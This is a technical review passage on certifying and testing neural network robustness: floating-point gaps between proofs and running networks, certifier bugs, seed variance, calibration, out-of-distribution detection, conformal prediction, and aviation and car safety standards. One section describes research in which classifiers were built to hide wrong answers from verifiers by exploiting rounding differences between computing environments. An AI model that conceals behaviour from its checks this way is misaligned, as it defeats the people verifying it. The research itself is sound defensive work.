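If two inputs differ by at most 0.1 in each value, their sums x₁ + x₂ differ by at most 0.2, and so do their differences x₁ − x₂. ReLU never makes a gap larger, so the two scores are at most 0.4 apart. If confidence means distance from zero, the earlier definition holds for every score more than 0.4 from zero. The weaker definition holds whenever both scores are more than 0.2 from zero, since scores on opposite sides of zero would then be more than 0.4 apart. This argument applies to every input, however rare.

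Athavale and colleagues' tool also tracks the difference between two inputs through the network, but with tighter bounds. It can handle networks with 500 ReLU units, or with six layers of 50, compared with 15 units for the previous method. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (2026) applies case splitting to the same problem. These networks are still far smaller than those verifiers can check around a single input. A global proof also doesn't establish that the network's outputs are correct.

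Mu and Lim replace the worst case with an average. Their "tower robustness" is the chance that the model is right on a random point near a random input. For each test input, they sample nearby points and test statistically whether the model fails on at most a share κ of them. If a share P of the inputs pass, and the test's error rate is at most α, then:

tower robustness > (1 − κ) · (P − α)/(1 + α)

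With P = 95% and κ = α = 1%, the lower limit is 92%. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the limit was over 90.6% for a network trained to withstand most random changes and slightly above 80% for an adversarially trained one. A network produced by certified training had one of the lowest limits, although that training is designed to make worst-case proofs easier. These figures apply to new inputs from the same source, but they are again averages.

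### The network that runs and the network in the proof

Most proofs assume that the network computes with exact real numbers. Real computers round each result, often to 32 bits, so the order of additions can matter:

16,777,216 + 1 − 16,777,216 = 0

16,777,216 − 16,777,216 + 1 = 1

The first sum comes to zero because the 32-bit format can't hold 16,777,217 and rounds it down. In 64-bit arithmetic, both sums come to 1. The order of additions in a network can depend on the hardware, the software and how many images it processes together, and may vary between runs.

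In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) hid bad behaviour from verifiers by adding units to a digit classifier. These units compute sums whose results depend on the computing environment, and they make the network give wrong answers when the result indicates a particular environment. One such network classified 98.11% of test digits correctly in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit. Another, running on a graphics card with the same software throughout, classified 0.11% correctly when it processed images one at a time and 98.11% in batches of ten.

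A verifier that covered every way of running these networks would have certified none of the images. All eight verifiers tested missed the hidden behaviour in at least two of the networks, although one of those two did not misbehave in any environment that Szász and colleagues tried.

Rounding seems much less dangerous when nobody has tampered with the network. In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Toby Murray took three ordinary image classifiers and searched within the usual radius of each certified test image for an image that the 32-bit network classified differently, but found none. A separate search did find false certificates, but only at radii of about two millionths or less.

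Murray then added a million to every value in the digit classifier's last hidden layer and subtracted the effect at the output. In exact arithmetic the two steps cancel almost completely, but in 32-bit arithmetic the large numbers cause large rounding errors. Accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, yet the search refuted 24 of 9,549 certificates. After similar tampering with the other two classifiers, the search refuted 204 and 370 certificates, or 2.5% and 7.9% of their respective totals.

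The main danger is therefore to someone who certifies a network supplied by a stranger. But Murray's reassuring result comes from a method that usually underestimates robustness, which leaves a margin for small errors. Complete verifiers leave no such margin, and *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) warns that rounding can invalidate many of the proofs that verifiers produce.

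There are several ways to make the proof match the running network:

- The developer can fix the order, precision and rounding of every operation, and have the verifier follow them exactly. *TAO* (2025) mentions software libraries that make results reproducible, but at some cost in speed and engineering effort.
- The certifier can allow for the largest possible rounding error, E. Murray's certifier requires the gap between two scores to exceed L · ε + E, where L limits how fast the gap can change. The bound holds whatever order the computer adds in. It lowered the share of certified digits only from 95.7% to 95.5%, but on CIFAR-10 the share fell from 46.1% to 18.9%. Measurements from a 64-bit run before deployment raised it again to 33.0%.
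- The network can use fixed-point arithmetic, which has a bounded rounding error.

The certifying program can also contain mistakes. In *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025) found that attackers could exploit flaws in earlier programs. A common way to calculate a layer's Lipschitz constant approaches the true value from below, so stopping early gives a constant that is too small and a certified radius that is too large. Brau and colleagues describe a demonstration in which a flawed program certified 98.42% of test digits at a radius of 1.58, although attacks succeeded within that distance. Tobler and colleagues wrote a replacement in Dafny, a language that lets a computer check proofs about the program.

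### Another seed, another result

A certificate applies to one trained network, and retraining can greatly change the results. Le and Cao trained ten small networks on handwritten digits, changing only the random seed, and tried to verify each on the same 100 images. They did the same with networks that sorted photographs of the surface of Mars by whether they showed frost.

| Task and l-infinity budget | Standard deviation of accuracy | Average share verified | Standard deviation of share verified |
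|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 0.006 | 0.06 points | 81.6% | 22.3 points |
| Digits, 0.007 | 0.06 points | 54.3% | 28.9 points |
| Digits, 0.008 | 0.06 points | 22.3% | 20.5 points |
| Mars frost, 0.0003 | 0.2 points | 77.3% | 6.0 points |
| Mars frost, 0.0009 | 0.2 points | 39.1% | 11.8 points |

The variation is real, but the digit results exaggerate it. Between budgets of 0.006 and 0.008, the average share drops by 59 points, so a small difference in robustness has a large effect on the share verified at any one budget. At that rate, a gap of 28.9 points corresponds to a difference of about 0.001, or 14%, in the budget that a network can withstand. Certified training might give more consistent results, but Le and Cao tested only ordinary training.

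Their criticism of the research literature is still fair. They list 11 papers whose largest reported improvements in certified robustness range from 2 to 10 points, none with a confidence interval. Some of those improvements may come from a favorable random seed.

A developer could train ten networks and keep the one that verifies best. To test whether its advantage would carry over to other images, Le and Cao split the 100 images into halves and compared the networks' results on the two. For digits the correlation was at least 0.97, so a seed that did well on one half also tended to do well on the other. For Mars frost it was as low as 0.31, although some of that weakness may be sampling noise because each half had only 50 images. This variation doesn't invalidate a proof about the network that the developer ships, but she has to run the verifier again after every retraining.

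### What a narrow guarantee is good for

The case for certificates concerns the inputs inside the certified region. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) calls standard testing fundamentally insufficient where errors are intolerable, as in aircraft software. Mu and Lim estimate that even a small picture of a digit can have more than 10²⁰⁰ neighbours within a typical perturbation budget, too many to test exhaustively.

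A proof also ends the cycle of attack and repair seen with the Go program, within the region it covers. If the certificate is sound for the network as it runs, no future attack can succeed inside that region. Cullen and colleagues accept this advantage and object mainly to people presenting such a guarantee as general security.

Even a narrow region can cover a real hazard, as the proved rules for the aircraft networks do. On a camera image, an l-infinity certificate of 1/255 covers all sensor noise that changes each colour value by at most one brightness step.

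## Can a model's own uncertainty give warning of a rare input?

A sign reader would not have to read every snowy stop sign correctly if it gave a reliable warning whenever a photograph was unlike its training data. The car could then slow down, fall back on its map or hand over to the driver. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) write in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* that people may not question a wrong answer given with 95% confidence, but can step in when a model reports high uncertainty.

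A model can be uncertain because its input is noisy or because it lacks knowledge. A speed-limit sign may be so blurred that it could be a 30 or an 80, and more training photographs would not settle which. Researchers call this aleatoric uncertainty. A sign half covered in snow may be readable, but the model has had few such signs to learn from. This is epistemic uncertainty, and more data can reduce it. A warning of rare inputs has to detect epistemic uncertainty. Gillis and Trappenberg stress that the division is a modelling convention, because the same variation can count as either kind depending on the model and its inputs. A sharper camera, for instance, would remove much of the blur.

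### Calibration is an average too

An image classifier turns its scores into probabilities, and the highest of these is its confidence. The model is calibrated if it is right on 80% of the inputs where its confidence is 80%, and likewise at every other level:

P(answer is right, given confidence t) = t, for every t

The usual measure is the expected calibration error. The tester sorts the n test inputs into bins by confidence and averages the gaps:

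ECE = Σ_b (n_b/n) · |accuracy in bin b − average confidence in bin b|

Suppose the sign reader reports 99% confidence on each of 10,000 photographs and misreads 100 of them. Its calibration error is zero, even if one of the 100 is the only snowy stop sign in the test, where a warning matters most. A single photograph can change the calibration error by at most 0.0001, which is too little to notice.

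A calibrated model can still be useless. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, point out that a model can achieve perfect calibration by ignoring the input and reporting how common each class is. If 30% of signs are speed limits and no other sign is as common, such a model answers "speed limit" with 30% confidence every time.

Developers often correct overconfidence with temperature scaling, which divides the model's scores by a number T before turning them into probabilities. If there are two possible answers and their scores differ by 4, T = 2 lowers the confidence in the higher-scoring answer from 98% to 88%. The developer chooses T using held-out data, so the scaling corrects the average error in confidence on inputs like those.

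Ovadia and colleagues tested temperature scaling and other methods on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet images distorted as in ImageNet-C. Calibration got worse as the distortion increased. Temperature scaling worked well on ordinary and slightly distorted images, but its calibration error rose significantly under stronger distortion. In a separate test, a classifier of handwritten digits was given images from a completely different dataset, and with most methods it gave confident answers.

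Temperature scaling can also fail to improve calibration on unfamiliar inputs in newer models. *Beyond Accuracy: Assessing Calibration of Geospatial Foundation Models* (2026) fitted the temperature T on clear satellite images and then added heavy cloud. The calibration error was 0.400 without temperature scaling and 0.403 with it. A final layer based on a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty grows with distance from the training data, roughly halved the overconfidence at similar accuracy.

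Robustness to attack doesn't ensure good calibration. Among the 326 image classifiers that Hesse and colleagues compared, calibration had no significant correlation with adversarial robustness. Adversarially trained models were slightly worse calibrated than ordinary ones, but that difference may be due to chance. Larger training sets cut calibration error by over 40%, while models trained to match images with text had nearly eight times the error of comparable ordinary classifiers. All these figures come from ordinary photographs, so they don't show how well calibrated the models are on rare ones.

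### Asking several networks

A deep ensemble consists of several networks, often five, trained on the same data from different random starting points. Its prediction is the average of theirs. Where the training data settle the answer, the networks should agree, so disagreement is a sign of lack of knowledge. If H(p) is the entropy of a prediction p, which measures how spread out its probabilities are, then:

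disagreement = H(average prediction) − average of H(each network's prediction)

Suppose that four networks each give "30" and "80" a probability of 50%. The average prediction is then 50% for each, so its entropy and the networks' average entropy are both 1 bit, and the disagreement is zero. If two networks instead give "30" a probability of 95% and the other two give it 5%, the average is still 50%, but each network has an entropy of only 0.29 bits, so the disagreement is 0.71 bits. The ensemble's confidence is the same in both cases, so only the disagreement distinguishes the blurred sign (the first case) from the unfamiliar one (the second).

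Bayesian methods reach a similar average from probability theory. They start with a prior distribution over the network's weights w, update it on the training data D, and average the predictions of all possible networks according to how well each fits:

p(y given x, D) = ∫ p(y given x, w) · p(w given D) dw

Nobody can compute this integral exactly for a large network. Variational inference approximates the distribution by giving each weight its own mean and spread, which doubles the number of parameters. Monte Carlo dropout trains one network with randomly chosen units switched off, continues to switch units off at random when the network is in use, and averages perhaps 100 runs. According to Gillis and Trappenberg, comparisons with slower but more exact methods show that fast approximations often differ substantially from the true distribution.

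Deep ensembles have been rated the gold standard, and Ovadia and colleagues' results support this for images. Ensembles had the best accuracy and calibration under strong distortion, and five networks gave most of the benefit of 50. Doubling the number of filters in a single network gave no such improvement, so the benefit didn't come from size alone. But the ranking can depend on the measure. In one test on shifted data in *Evaluating Prediction Uncertainty Estimates from BatchEnsemble* (2026), the ensemble assigned a higher likelihood to the right answers than the other methods did, but a single network was better calibrated.

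An ensemble gives no warning if all its networks make the same mistake. Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis (2026), in *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift*, tested for this kind of problem in models that predict a number, such as the output of a power plant. Each method had to produce intervals that should contain the true value 95% of the time. The deep ensemble's intervals contained it 96% of the time on ordinary test data, but only 60% of the time on data from conditions that were rare or absent in training, such as days hotter than any the model had seen. The intervals tended to be wider where the errors were larger, but they weren't wide enough, because networks with ReLU units extend their last trend in a straight line and may happen to extend it in the same direction.

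### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

An out-of-distribution detector gives each input a familiarity score and flags the input if the score is below a threshold. The simplest detector uses the classifier's own confidence as this score. Others measure how far the classifier's internal features for the input lie from those for training images, or check statistics of the activations in many layers.

Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *One Model, Many Behaviors*, tested 21 detectors on 56 ImageNet classifiers with the same architecture but different training. The unfamiliar images came from eight collections, mostly showing things outside ImageNet's 1,000 classes. The table gives the chance that a detector scores the first kind of image higher than the second, so 50% is guessing:

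| Detector | Correctly classified against unfamiliar | Misclassified against unfamiliar | Correctly classified against misclassified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 90.7% | 67.7% | 84.8% |
| Distance to nearest training images (KNN) | 89.1% | 84.0% | 63.2% |
| Statistics from many layers (GRAM) | 89.7% | 89.7% | 50.0% |

Confidence is best at detecting mistakes on familiar images, but it doesn't separate familiar images from unfamiliar ones well. GRAM detects unfamiliar images equally well whether or not the classifier gets the familiar ones right, but it gives no information about mistakes on familiar images. A developer who wants warning of both mistakes and unfamiliar images would probably need two detectors.

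No detector was best for every classifier. Among classifiers less accurate than the standard one (76%), most of which were adversarially trained, detection got worse as accuracy fell. Among more accurate classifiers, detection got slightly worse as accuracy rose, but the correlation was very weak (−0.08). The researchers also tuned some detectors' settings using unfamiliar images, which a developer worried about unknown hazards wouldn't have.

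The difficulty of the test matters even more. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026) takes its unfamiliar images from ImageNet's own validation set. With the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images, the best combination of classifier and detector still accepted 64.4% of the unfamiliar ones. The classifier that did best on other collections accepted 21.2% of their unfamiliar images but 65.0% of those in *Fi-ImageNet-1k*.

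False alarms are a further problem when the target is rare. At the same threshold, a car that passes 1,000 signs a day gets about 50 false alarms, but it passes a snowy stop sign only once every ten days on average. If the detector caught every snowy stop sign, there would be about 500 false alarms for each correct alarm. If it missed 64.4% of them, there would be about 1,400. A driver would soon learn to ignore such a warning. More false alarms might be acceptable if the car only slowed down slightly in response, but probably not 50 a day.

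These tests also differ from the sign reader's problem because they use new kinds of object. A snowy stop sign belongs to a class the model knows, and flagging it is useful only if the model would misread it. The test results are therefore only indirect evidence of how well a model can flag known objects that it would misread in unusual conditions.

### Refusing the least certain inputs

In selective prediction, the model answers only when its confidence is above a threshold. (Randomised smoothing also abstains, when its vote is too close.) The gain depends on whether the refused inputs are the ones that the model would have got wrong. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, start from the best case. If a model is right on a share a of all inputs and answers a share c of them, its accuracy on those can't exceed:

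1 if c ≤ a, or a/c if c > a

A model that gets 900 of 1,000 inputs right is 90% accurate. If it refuses 50 inputs that it would have got wrong, its accuracy on the rest rises to 94.7%. If it refuses exactly the 100 errors, accuracy reaches 100%. If only half of the 100 refused inputs are errors, accuracy is 850/900, or 94.4%. If it refuses 100 at random, accuracy stays at about 90%.

The order of the confidence scores therefore matters more than their exact values. If a correction lowers every score but keeps their order, the model refuses the same inputs. Temperature scaling can change the order a little, but in Rabanser and Papernot's tests on CIFAR-100 it improved calibration and left the gap to the best case almost unchanged. Deep ensembles reduced the gap the most, because averaging several networks changes which inputs get the lowest scores.

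The gap grew under distribution shift, both on distorted CIFAR-10 images and on tissue slides from another hospital. Letting the model refuse to answer when it was unsure no longer reliably removed the hard cases. A warning would be most useful under such shifts, but a sign reader that is 99% confident about a snowy stop sign will answer even if it is wrong.

### Prediction sets with a guarantee

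Split conformal prediction replaces the single answer with a set of answers and guarantees how often the set contains the right one. This probability is the coverage. For a coverage of 90%, the procedure is:

1. Set aside 999 labelled photographs that the model did not train on.
2. Give each a score of 1 minus the probability that the model assigns to the right answer.
3. Sort the scores and take the 900th smallest as the cut-off, because 0.9 × (999 + 1) = 900.
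4. For a new photograph, return every answer whose score is no higher than the cut-off.

If the cut-off is 0.7, the set contains every answer with a probability of at least 30%. For a photograph to which the model assigns 50% for "stop sign", 35% for "speed limit" and 15% for "give way", the set contains the first two.

If the new photograph comes from the same source as the 999, its score is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 1,000. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 900, in which case the set contains the right answer. Ties can only raise the coverage. This proof requires exchangeability, which means that every order of the 1,000 photographs is equally likely. It holds for any model, though a bad one produces larger sets.

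The 90% is an average over possible calibration sets as well as over new photographs. With 999 calibration photographs, a single developer's coverage will usually be between about 88% and 92%.

Exchangeability is easy to break by accident. Lawal and colleagues predicted the remaining life of aircraft engines, with a coverage target of 95%. Split conformal prediction covered 96% of cases from new engines when they calibrated on whole engines held out of training. Coverage fell to 90% when they drew the calibration data at random, so that the training data included other readings from the same engines. In the worst band of remaining life, it fell from 90% to 78%.

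### Why rare inputs can go uncovered

Suppose 1% of inputs are rare and their prediction sets never contain the right answer. If coverage on the other 99% is 90.9%, overall coverage is 0.99 × 90.9%, or 90%, and the guarantee still holds. If the rare inputs are snowy stop signs, which make up 0.01% of inputs, coverage on the rest needs to be only 90.01%. A calibration set of 999 random photographs is unlikely to reveal the failure, because it has about a 90% chance of including no snowy stop sign.

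*The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor whose predictions are right for 95% of patients overall but for nobody under 25. Each patient would rather have conditional coverage, meaning that the predictions are right for 95% of patients exactly like her. Vovk (2012) and Lei and Wasserman (2014) had proved that no useful method can guarantee this without assumptions about the data. When the input varies continuously, a method that guarantees conditional coverage for every possible distribution must give intervals of infinite average length at almost every input. A finite sample almost never contains the exact input in question, so it can't rule out quite different outcomes there.

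Barber and colleagues asked whether a weaker guarantee was possible, with coverage of 1 − α for every group that makes up at least a share δ of the population. A crude way to achieve this is to raise the overall coverage to 1 − αδ. Even if every failure fell in one such group, that group would still have coverage of at least 1 − α. They proved that no method without assumptions can do essentially better. To guarantee 90% coverage for every group at least as large as the snowy stop signs, the crude method needs an overall coverage of 99.999%. That takes at least 99,999 calibration photographs, and with fewer, the prediction set has to contain every possible answer.

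Practical remedies therefore provide weaker guarantees. A developer can choose some groups in advance, such as snow, fog and darkness, and calculate a separate cut-off for each. With 99 labelled photographs of snowy signs, the cut-off for 90% coverage is the 90th smallest score. With fewer than nine, there is no finite cut-off. Separate cut-offs work well for hazards that developers have anticipated and can collect examples of, but they don't help with other hazards. Barber and colleagues also show how to cover groups of similar patients without fixing one list of separate groups, but this makes the prediction intervals wider by an amount that depends on how complex the collection of groups is.

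### Weighting for a shift

If the conditions of use differ from those of calibration in a known way, the developer can weight each calibration case by its probability in use divided by its probability in calibration, as in importance sampling. The cut-off is then the score at which the calibration cases reach 90% of the total weight, where the total includes the new input. If the 999 calibration cases have a weight of 1 each and the new input has a weight of 200, the total is 1,199, and 90% of that is about 1,079. The calibration cases add up to only 999, so the method returns every possible answer, which is in effect an abstention.

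Models seem to need some way to abstain. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) summarises theoretical work showing that a guarantee under arbitrary shift requires either making assumptions about the shift or allowing the model not to answer.

Lawal and colleagues compared the weighted method with 11 others on seven engineering datasets. The table shows how often some of these methods' 95% intervals contained the true value. Under mild shift, the test data came mostly from one end of a range that the training data also covered. Under severe shift, the test data came from conditions that the training data hardly represented.

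| Method | No shift | Mild shift | Mild shift, worst group | Severe shift | Width under severe shift, as share of full range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 96% | 91% | 81% | 60% | 41% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 96% | 93% | 85% | 65% | 31% |
| Variational inference | 96% | 90% | 81% | 54% | 29% |
| Split conformal | 96% | 89% | 79% | 48% | 22% |
| Conformal with Gaussian process | 96% | 94% | 90% | 75% | 67% |
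| Shift-weighted conformal | 96% | 95% | 91% | 88%, when it answered | 36% |

Split conformal prediction, shift-weighted conformal prediction and the neural methods all failed badly under severe shift. The two conformal methods might have done better with a neural network than with the decision trees they used, which can't follow a trend beyond the training data. The Gaussian process kept more coverage, mainly because its intervals were two thirds as wide as the whole range of possible values, which makes them of little practical use.

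The weighted method abstained on 85% of cases under severe shift, and on 98% where the new conditions lay entirely outside the training range. Abstaining is the right response to a rare input, and this is the clearest example in this comparison of a model's uncertainty giving a useful warning. But the method isn't fully reliable. On old concrete, it gave predictions for only 3% of cases, and its intervals contained the true strength in 67% of those. It also needs a batch of unlabelled inputs from the new conditions to estimate the weights, so it is more useful to a car maker preparing for a foggy region than to a car that encounters a single unfamiliar sign.

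Weighting also can't correct for a change in how inputs relate to the quantity being predicted. For an air-quality sensor calibrated before December, winter readings were mostly within the earlier range, but the cold and the sensor's age had changed how they related to the actual pollution. Monthly coverage of one model's intervals fell from at least 93% before December to about 70% in winter, and data from the earlier months gave no sign of the coming drop.

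### When an attacker targets the uncertainty

An attacker who can alter the input can target the model's uncertainty estimate as well as its answer. She can search for a change that makes the model confident in a wrong answer or makes the detector classify an unfamiliar input as familiar. She can also raise the model's uncertainty on ordinary inputs so that the system keeps rejecting them. High confidence is therefore not evidence that the input is unaltered.

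Ordinary conformal guarantees fail too, because altered inputs are not exchangeable with clean calibration data. Zargarbashi and Bojchevski (2025) found in *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate* that very small attacks pushed coverage on CIFAR-10 close to zero. Robust conformal prediction restores the guarantee for every change within a budget r by adding to the prediction set any answer that could have been in the clean image's set.

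Their method does this with the mathematics of randomised smoothing. It scores each answer on many noisy copies of the image, and includes the answer if its score passes a threshold on at least a share p of the copies. To allow for an attack of l2 size r, it lowers p by the most that such an attack could reduce a smoothed vote. With p = 60%, noise of σ = 0.5 and r = 0.25, the required share drops to 40%, so more answers qualify and the sets get larger.

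The increase in set size depends on the method and the number of classes. On ImageNet with a 90% target, the best earlier smoothing method returned all 1,000 classes once Zargarbashi and Bojchevski accounted for the limited number of noisy copies. Their method gives smaller sets and needs about 150 copies on CIFAR-10, compared with up to 10,000 for earlier methods. *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust* (2025) reduces the number to one per input. *Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks* (2025) avoids noisy copies by limiting how fast the scores can change. In one additional run on ImageNet, with a budget of only 0.02, the method's sets averaged 118.5 classes and covered 97.5% of images, well above the 90% target.

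The robust guarantee is still an average over clean inputs, so it can hold even if the prediction sets leave out the correct label for every snowy stop sign. Zargarbashi and Bojchevski also note that nobody has yet linked this kind of robustness to robustness under distribution shift.

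## What evidence do regulators and safety standards accept?

Aviation authorities approve flight software by examining how the developer designed, wrote and tested it. They don't measure how often it fails, because testing can't confirm failure rates as low as aviation requires. The examination requires people to understand the program in detail, which they can't do with a trained network.

### How authorities approve conventional software

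Under DO-178C, the aircraft software standard, software whose failure could be catastrophic has to meet Level A. Level B is for hazardous failures, Level C for major ones and Level D for minor ones. The developer then works roughly as follows:

1. Write down what the system must do, and break each requirement into smaller ones until a programmer can turn them directly into code.
2. Link every requirement to the code that carries it out, and every piece of code to a requirement. This traceability reveals missing functions and code that nobody asked for.
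3. Write tests from the requirements and measure how much of the code they exercise.

Suppose a program should sound an alarm if the aircraft is low and its wheels are up. One test with both conditions true runs every line, which is enough for Level C. Level B also requires a test in which the alarm stays silent, such as when the aircraft is high and its wheels are down. If the programmer typed "or" instead of "and", the program would still pass both tests. Level A requires tests showing that each condition alone can change the result, so one of them must have the aircraft low with its wheels down. The faulty program would sound a false alarm in that test.

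None of this evidence produces a failure rate. According to *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, a concept paper that the EU's aviation safety agency (EASA) published in March 2024, engineers don't quantify the reliability of software. They assume that a recognised development process makes dangerous errors unlikely enough, and calculate failure rates only for the hardware and the incoming data.

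A joint industry committee is writing a new standard for machine learning in aviation, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025). It explains that people can't directly understand a learned model's design or trace its details to what the system is supposed to do. Engineers can trace the arithmetic code to a requirement, but no requirement explains why one of a million weights is 0.0137 and not 0.0142. Code coverage also becomes uninformative, because processing a single photograph runs nearly every line of a network's code whether or not the answer is right. Neuron coverage was meant to replace it, but is only weakly linked to the failures that tests find.

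### What aviation guidance asks for

EASA's concept paper is guidance and not yet law. It covers systems that assist a person or share tasks with one, and its aim is that they should be no riskier than equivalent conventional systems. EASA asks the developer for:

- a definition of the conditions that the network has to handle, with data that cover them;
- tests in adverse conditions (such as snow and fog for a camera), on inputs from outside the defined conditions, and on adversarial examples;
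- a conservative estimate of the probability of each kind of failure, if the safety assessment needs numbers;
- a monitor that detects inputs outside the defined conditions, and a safe response to them;
- records from use that show whether the original assumptions still hold.

EASA calls formal methods promising for robustness, but notes that they seem "limited to local evaluations". It sets no threshold and leaves the developer to define acceptable levels for each use. However, it suggests looking for conditions in which errors are concentrated, then restricting use or adding safeguards. A developer following this advice would restrict or safeguard a landing aid that fails in low sun, even if its average performance is good, as long as the test data include enough low sun to reveal the problem.

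One of EASA's requirements is very hard to meet. The developer should provide a generalisation bound, a limit on how far the error rate in use can differ from the one in development. A classical bound, which holds with probability 1 − δ, is:

gap < √([d · ln(2n/d) + ln(1/δ)] / n)

Here n is the number of training examples, and d measures how many different patterns the type of model could fit. With d = 1 million and n = 10 million, the limit is about 55 percentage points, which is too large to be useful. Reducing it to one point would take about 124 billion examples. EASA accepts that such bounds are often too loose for neural networks and suggests a large separate test set instead. This gives an ordinary test statistic, which EASA warns is an average.

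EASA responds to the remaining doubt by limiting what learned components may do. At first it will accept them only up to Level C, and it won't accept systems that keep learning in use.

EASA is developing formal rules. In November 2025 it proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, based on the 2024 paper (EASA, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*). AIN's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025) reported that a second proposal would follow in 2026. In June 2026 EASA also invited comments on a third issue of the concept paper, which adds reinforcement learning and systems that operate with little or no human involvement (EASA, 2026).

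The committee's standard, ARP6983 / ED-324, is still a draft. As of August 2025, it covered only models trained on labelled examples and then frozen, and developers could not use it for anything above Level C. The first ballot drew about 1,800 comments. The committee planned to publish in June 2026, but EUROCAE's *WG-114* page now gives a target of 31 December 2026.

### Cars, general standards and EU law

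ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that arise although nothing in the car has broken, such as when a sign reader works as designed but misreads a snowy stop sign. It sorts driving situations by whether they are hazardous and whether the developer knows about them. Developers must make the known hazards safe enough and search for unknown ones until they can argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. They choose their own criterion for acceptable risk and derive a test target from it, such as a number of miles to drive without a certain error. ISO/PAS 8800, a specification from December 2024, extends this approach to AI components. It covers their data, training, testing and monitoring in use, and requires developers to argue that the components are safe.

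The ISO/IEC 24029 series describes how to assess the robustness of neural networks, but not how robust they must be. Part 1 (2021) surveys the methods and Part 2 (2023) covers formal ones. A draft of Part 3 presents statistical methods as a complement to other kinds.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Developers must state the accuracy in the instructions for use and, where appropriate, take measures against adversarial examples. The article lists backups and fail-safe plans as possible ways to achieve robustness. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. Article 15 affects aircraft and cars only indirectly, because lawmakers must consider it when writing the rules for those products. EASA proposed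 its specifications in response to this part of the Act.

None of the published documents sets a figure that a network has to reach. They differ in the kinds of evidence they ask for:

| Document | Status | Adversarial tests | Formal proof | Failure-rate evidence | Monitoring in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EASA concept paper | Guidance, 2024 | Yes | Suggested | Yes, where the assessment needs it | Yes |
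| ARP6983 / ED-324 | Draft | Security is outside the first issue | Not in the 2025 outline | Performance thresholds | Not in the 2025 outline |
| ISO 21448 | Standard, 2022 | No, it excludes attacks | Not required | Yes, against the developer's target | Yes |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Specification, 2024 | Not prescribed | Not prescribed | Against the developer's targets | Yes |
| ISO/IEC 24029 | Parts 1 and 2 published, Part 3 draft | Optional | Part 2 explains how | Part 3 covers statistical methods | Optional |
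| AI Act, Article 15 | Law, duties postponed | Measures against attacks, where appropriate | No | Stated accuracy only | Under other articles |

### A safety case for a runway detector

A safety case is a structured argument that a product is safe enough for a stated use. It breaks a claim about the whole product into smaller claims and states the evidence and assumptions behind each. A method that can't establish reliability on its own may still provide good evidence for one of the smaller claims.

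*Neural Network Based Runway Landing Guidance for General Aviation Autoland* (Balduzzi, Ferrari Bravo and colleagues, 2021) assesses a real learned component as part of a joint project between the Swiss company Daedalean and the FAA, the US aviation authority. The component is part of a landing aid for small aircraft. A neural network locates the runway's corners in images from a forward-facing camera, and conventional software calculates the aircraft's position from them and filters out brief errors. The system is intended for hard runways in daylight and good visibility.

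Suppose the maker of a similar system wants to claim that it gives dangerously wrong guidance without warning on at most one approach in a million. The evidence could be divided up like this:

| Evidence | Claim it can support | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Operating limits | Pilots use the system only in daylight and good visibility | Weather that changes during an approach |
| Test statistics from new runways | The network is wrong on at most 1 approach in 1,000 | Rare conditions within the limits |
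| Stress tests | Known hazards, such as low sun, don't cause dangerous errors | Hazards that nobody thought of |
| Certificates | Slight sensor noise can't move the detected corners far | Larger changes, and images nobody certified |
| Run-time monitor | It detects at least 90% of the network's errors | Errors on images that look familiar |
| Comparison with GPS | It catches at least 99% of the errors that the monitor misses | Faults in the GPS data |

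Multiplying the three failure rates gives 0.001 × 0.1 × 0.01, or one in a million. By the 3/n bound, showing that rate by testing the whole system would take 3 million approaches without a failure. Testing the parts separately takes 3,000 approaches on which the network is right, 30 network errors that the monitor catches, and 300 errors that the monitor misses but the GPS comparison catches. Engineers can get those errors from stress tests instead of waiting for them in flight. Each limit has 95% confidence, so all three hold together with at least 85% confidence.

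This saving depends on the errors in the stress tests resembling those in use. If low sun causes most real errors and the monitor never detects them, it will miss most errors in use despite its 90% success rate in the tests. The backup should also fail for different reasons from the main network. GPS is a good choice because glare doesn't affect it, whereas a second network trained on the same images might make the same mistakes. EASA tells developers to check that errors in supposedly independent parts are uncorrelated.

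Even a failure rate of one in a million approaches may be too high. EASA says that this kind of landing aid could contribute to hazardous failures, which aviation normally limits to about one per ten million flight hours. At one approach per flight hour, the claimed rate would be ten times that limit.

Balduzzi and colleagues' actual evidence was more modest. Their flight tests in Florida in March 2021, which FAA researchers attended, consisted of two flights and eighteen approaches. They report that the system performed well and that they understood its failures. But even eighteen perfect approaches would only bound the failure probability at about 15% per approach, so most of the argument relies on recorded images, a detector for unfamiliar inputs, and an analysis of how long errors persist from one video frame to the next. They describe their safety assessment as limited in scope but containing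 all the elements of a complete one. The project was research and did not lead to regulatory approval.

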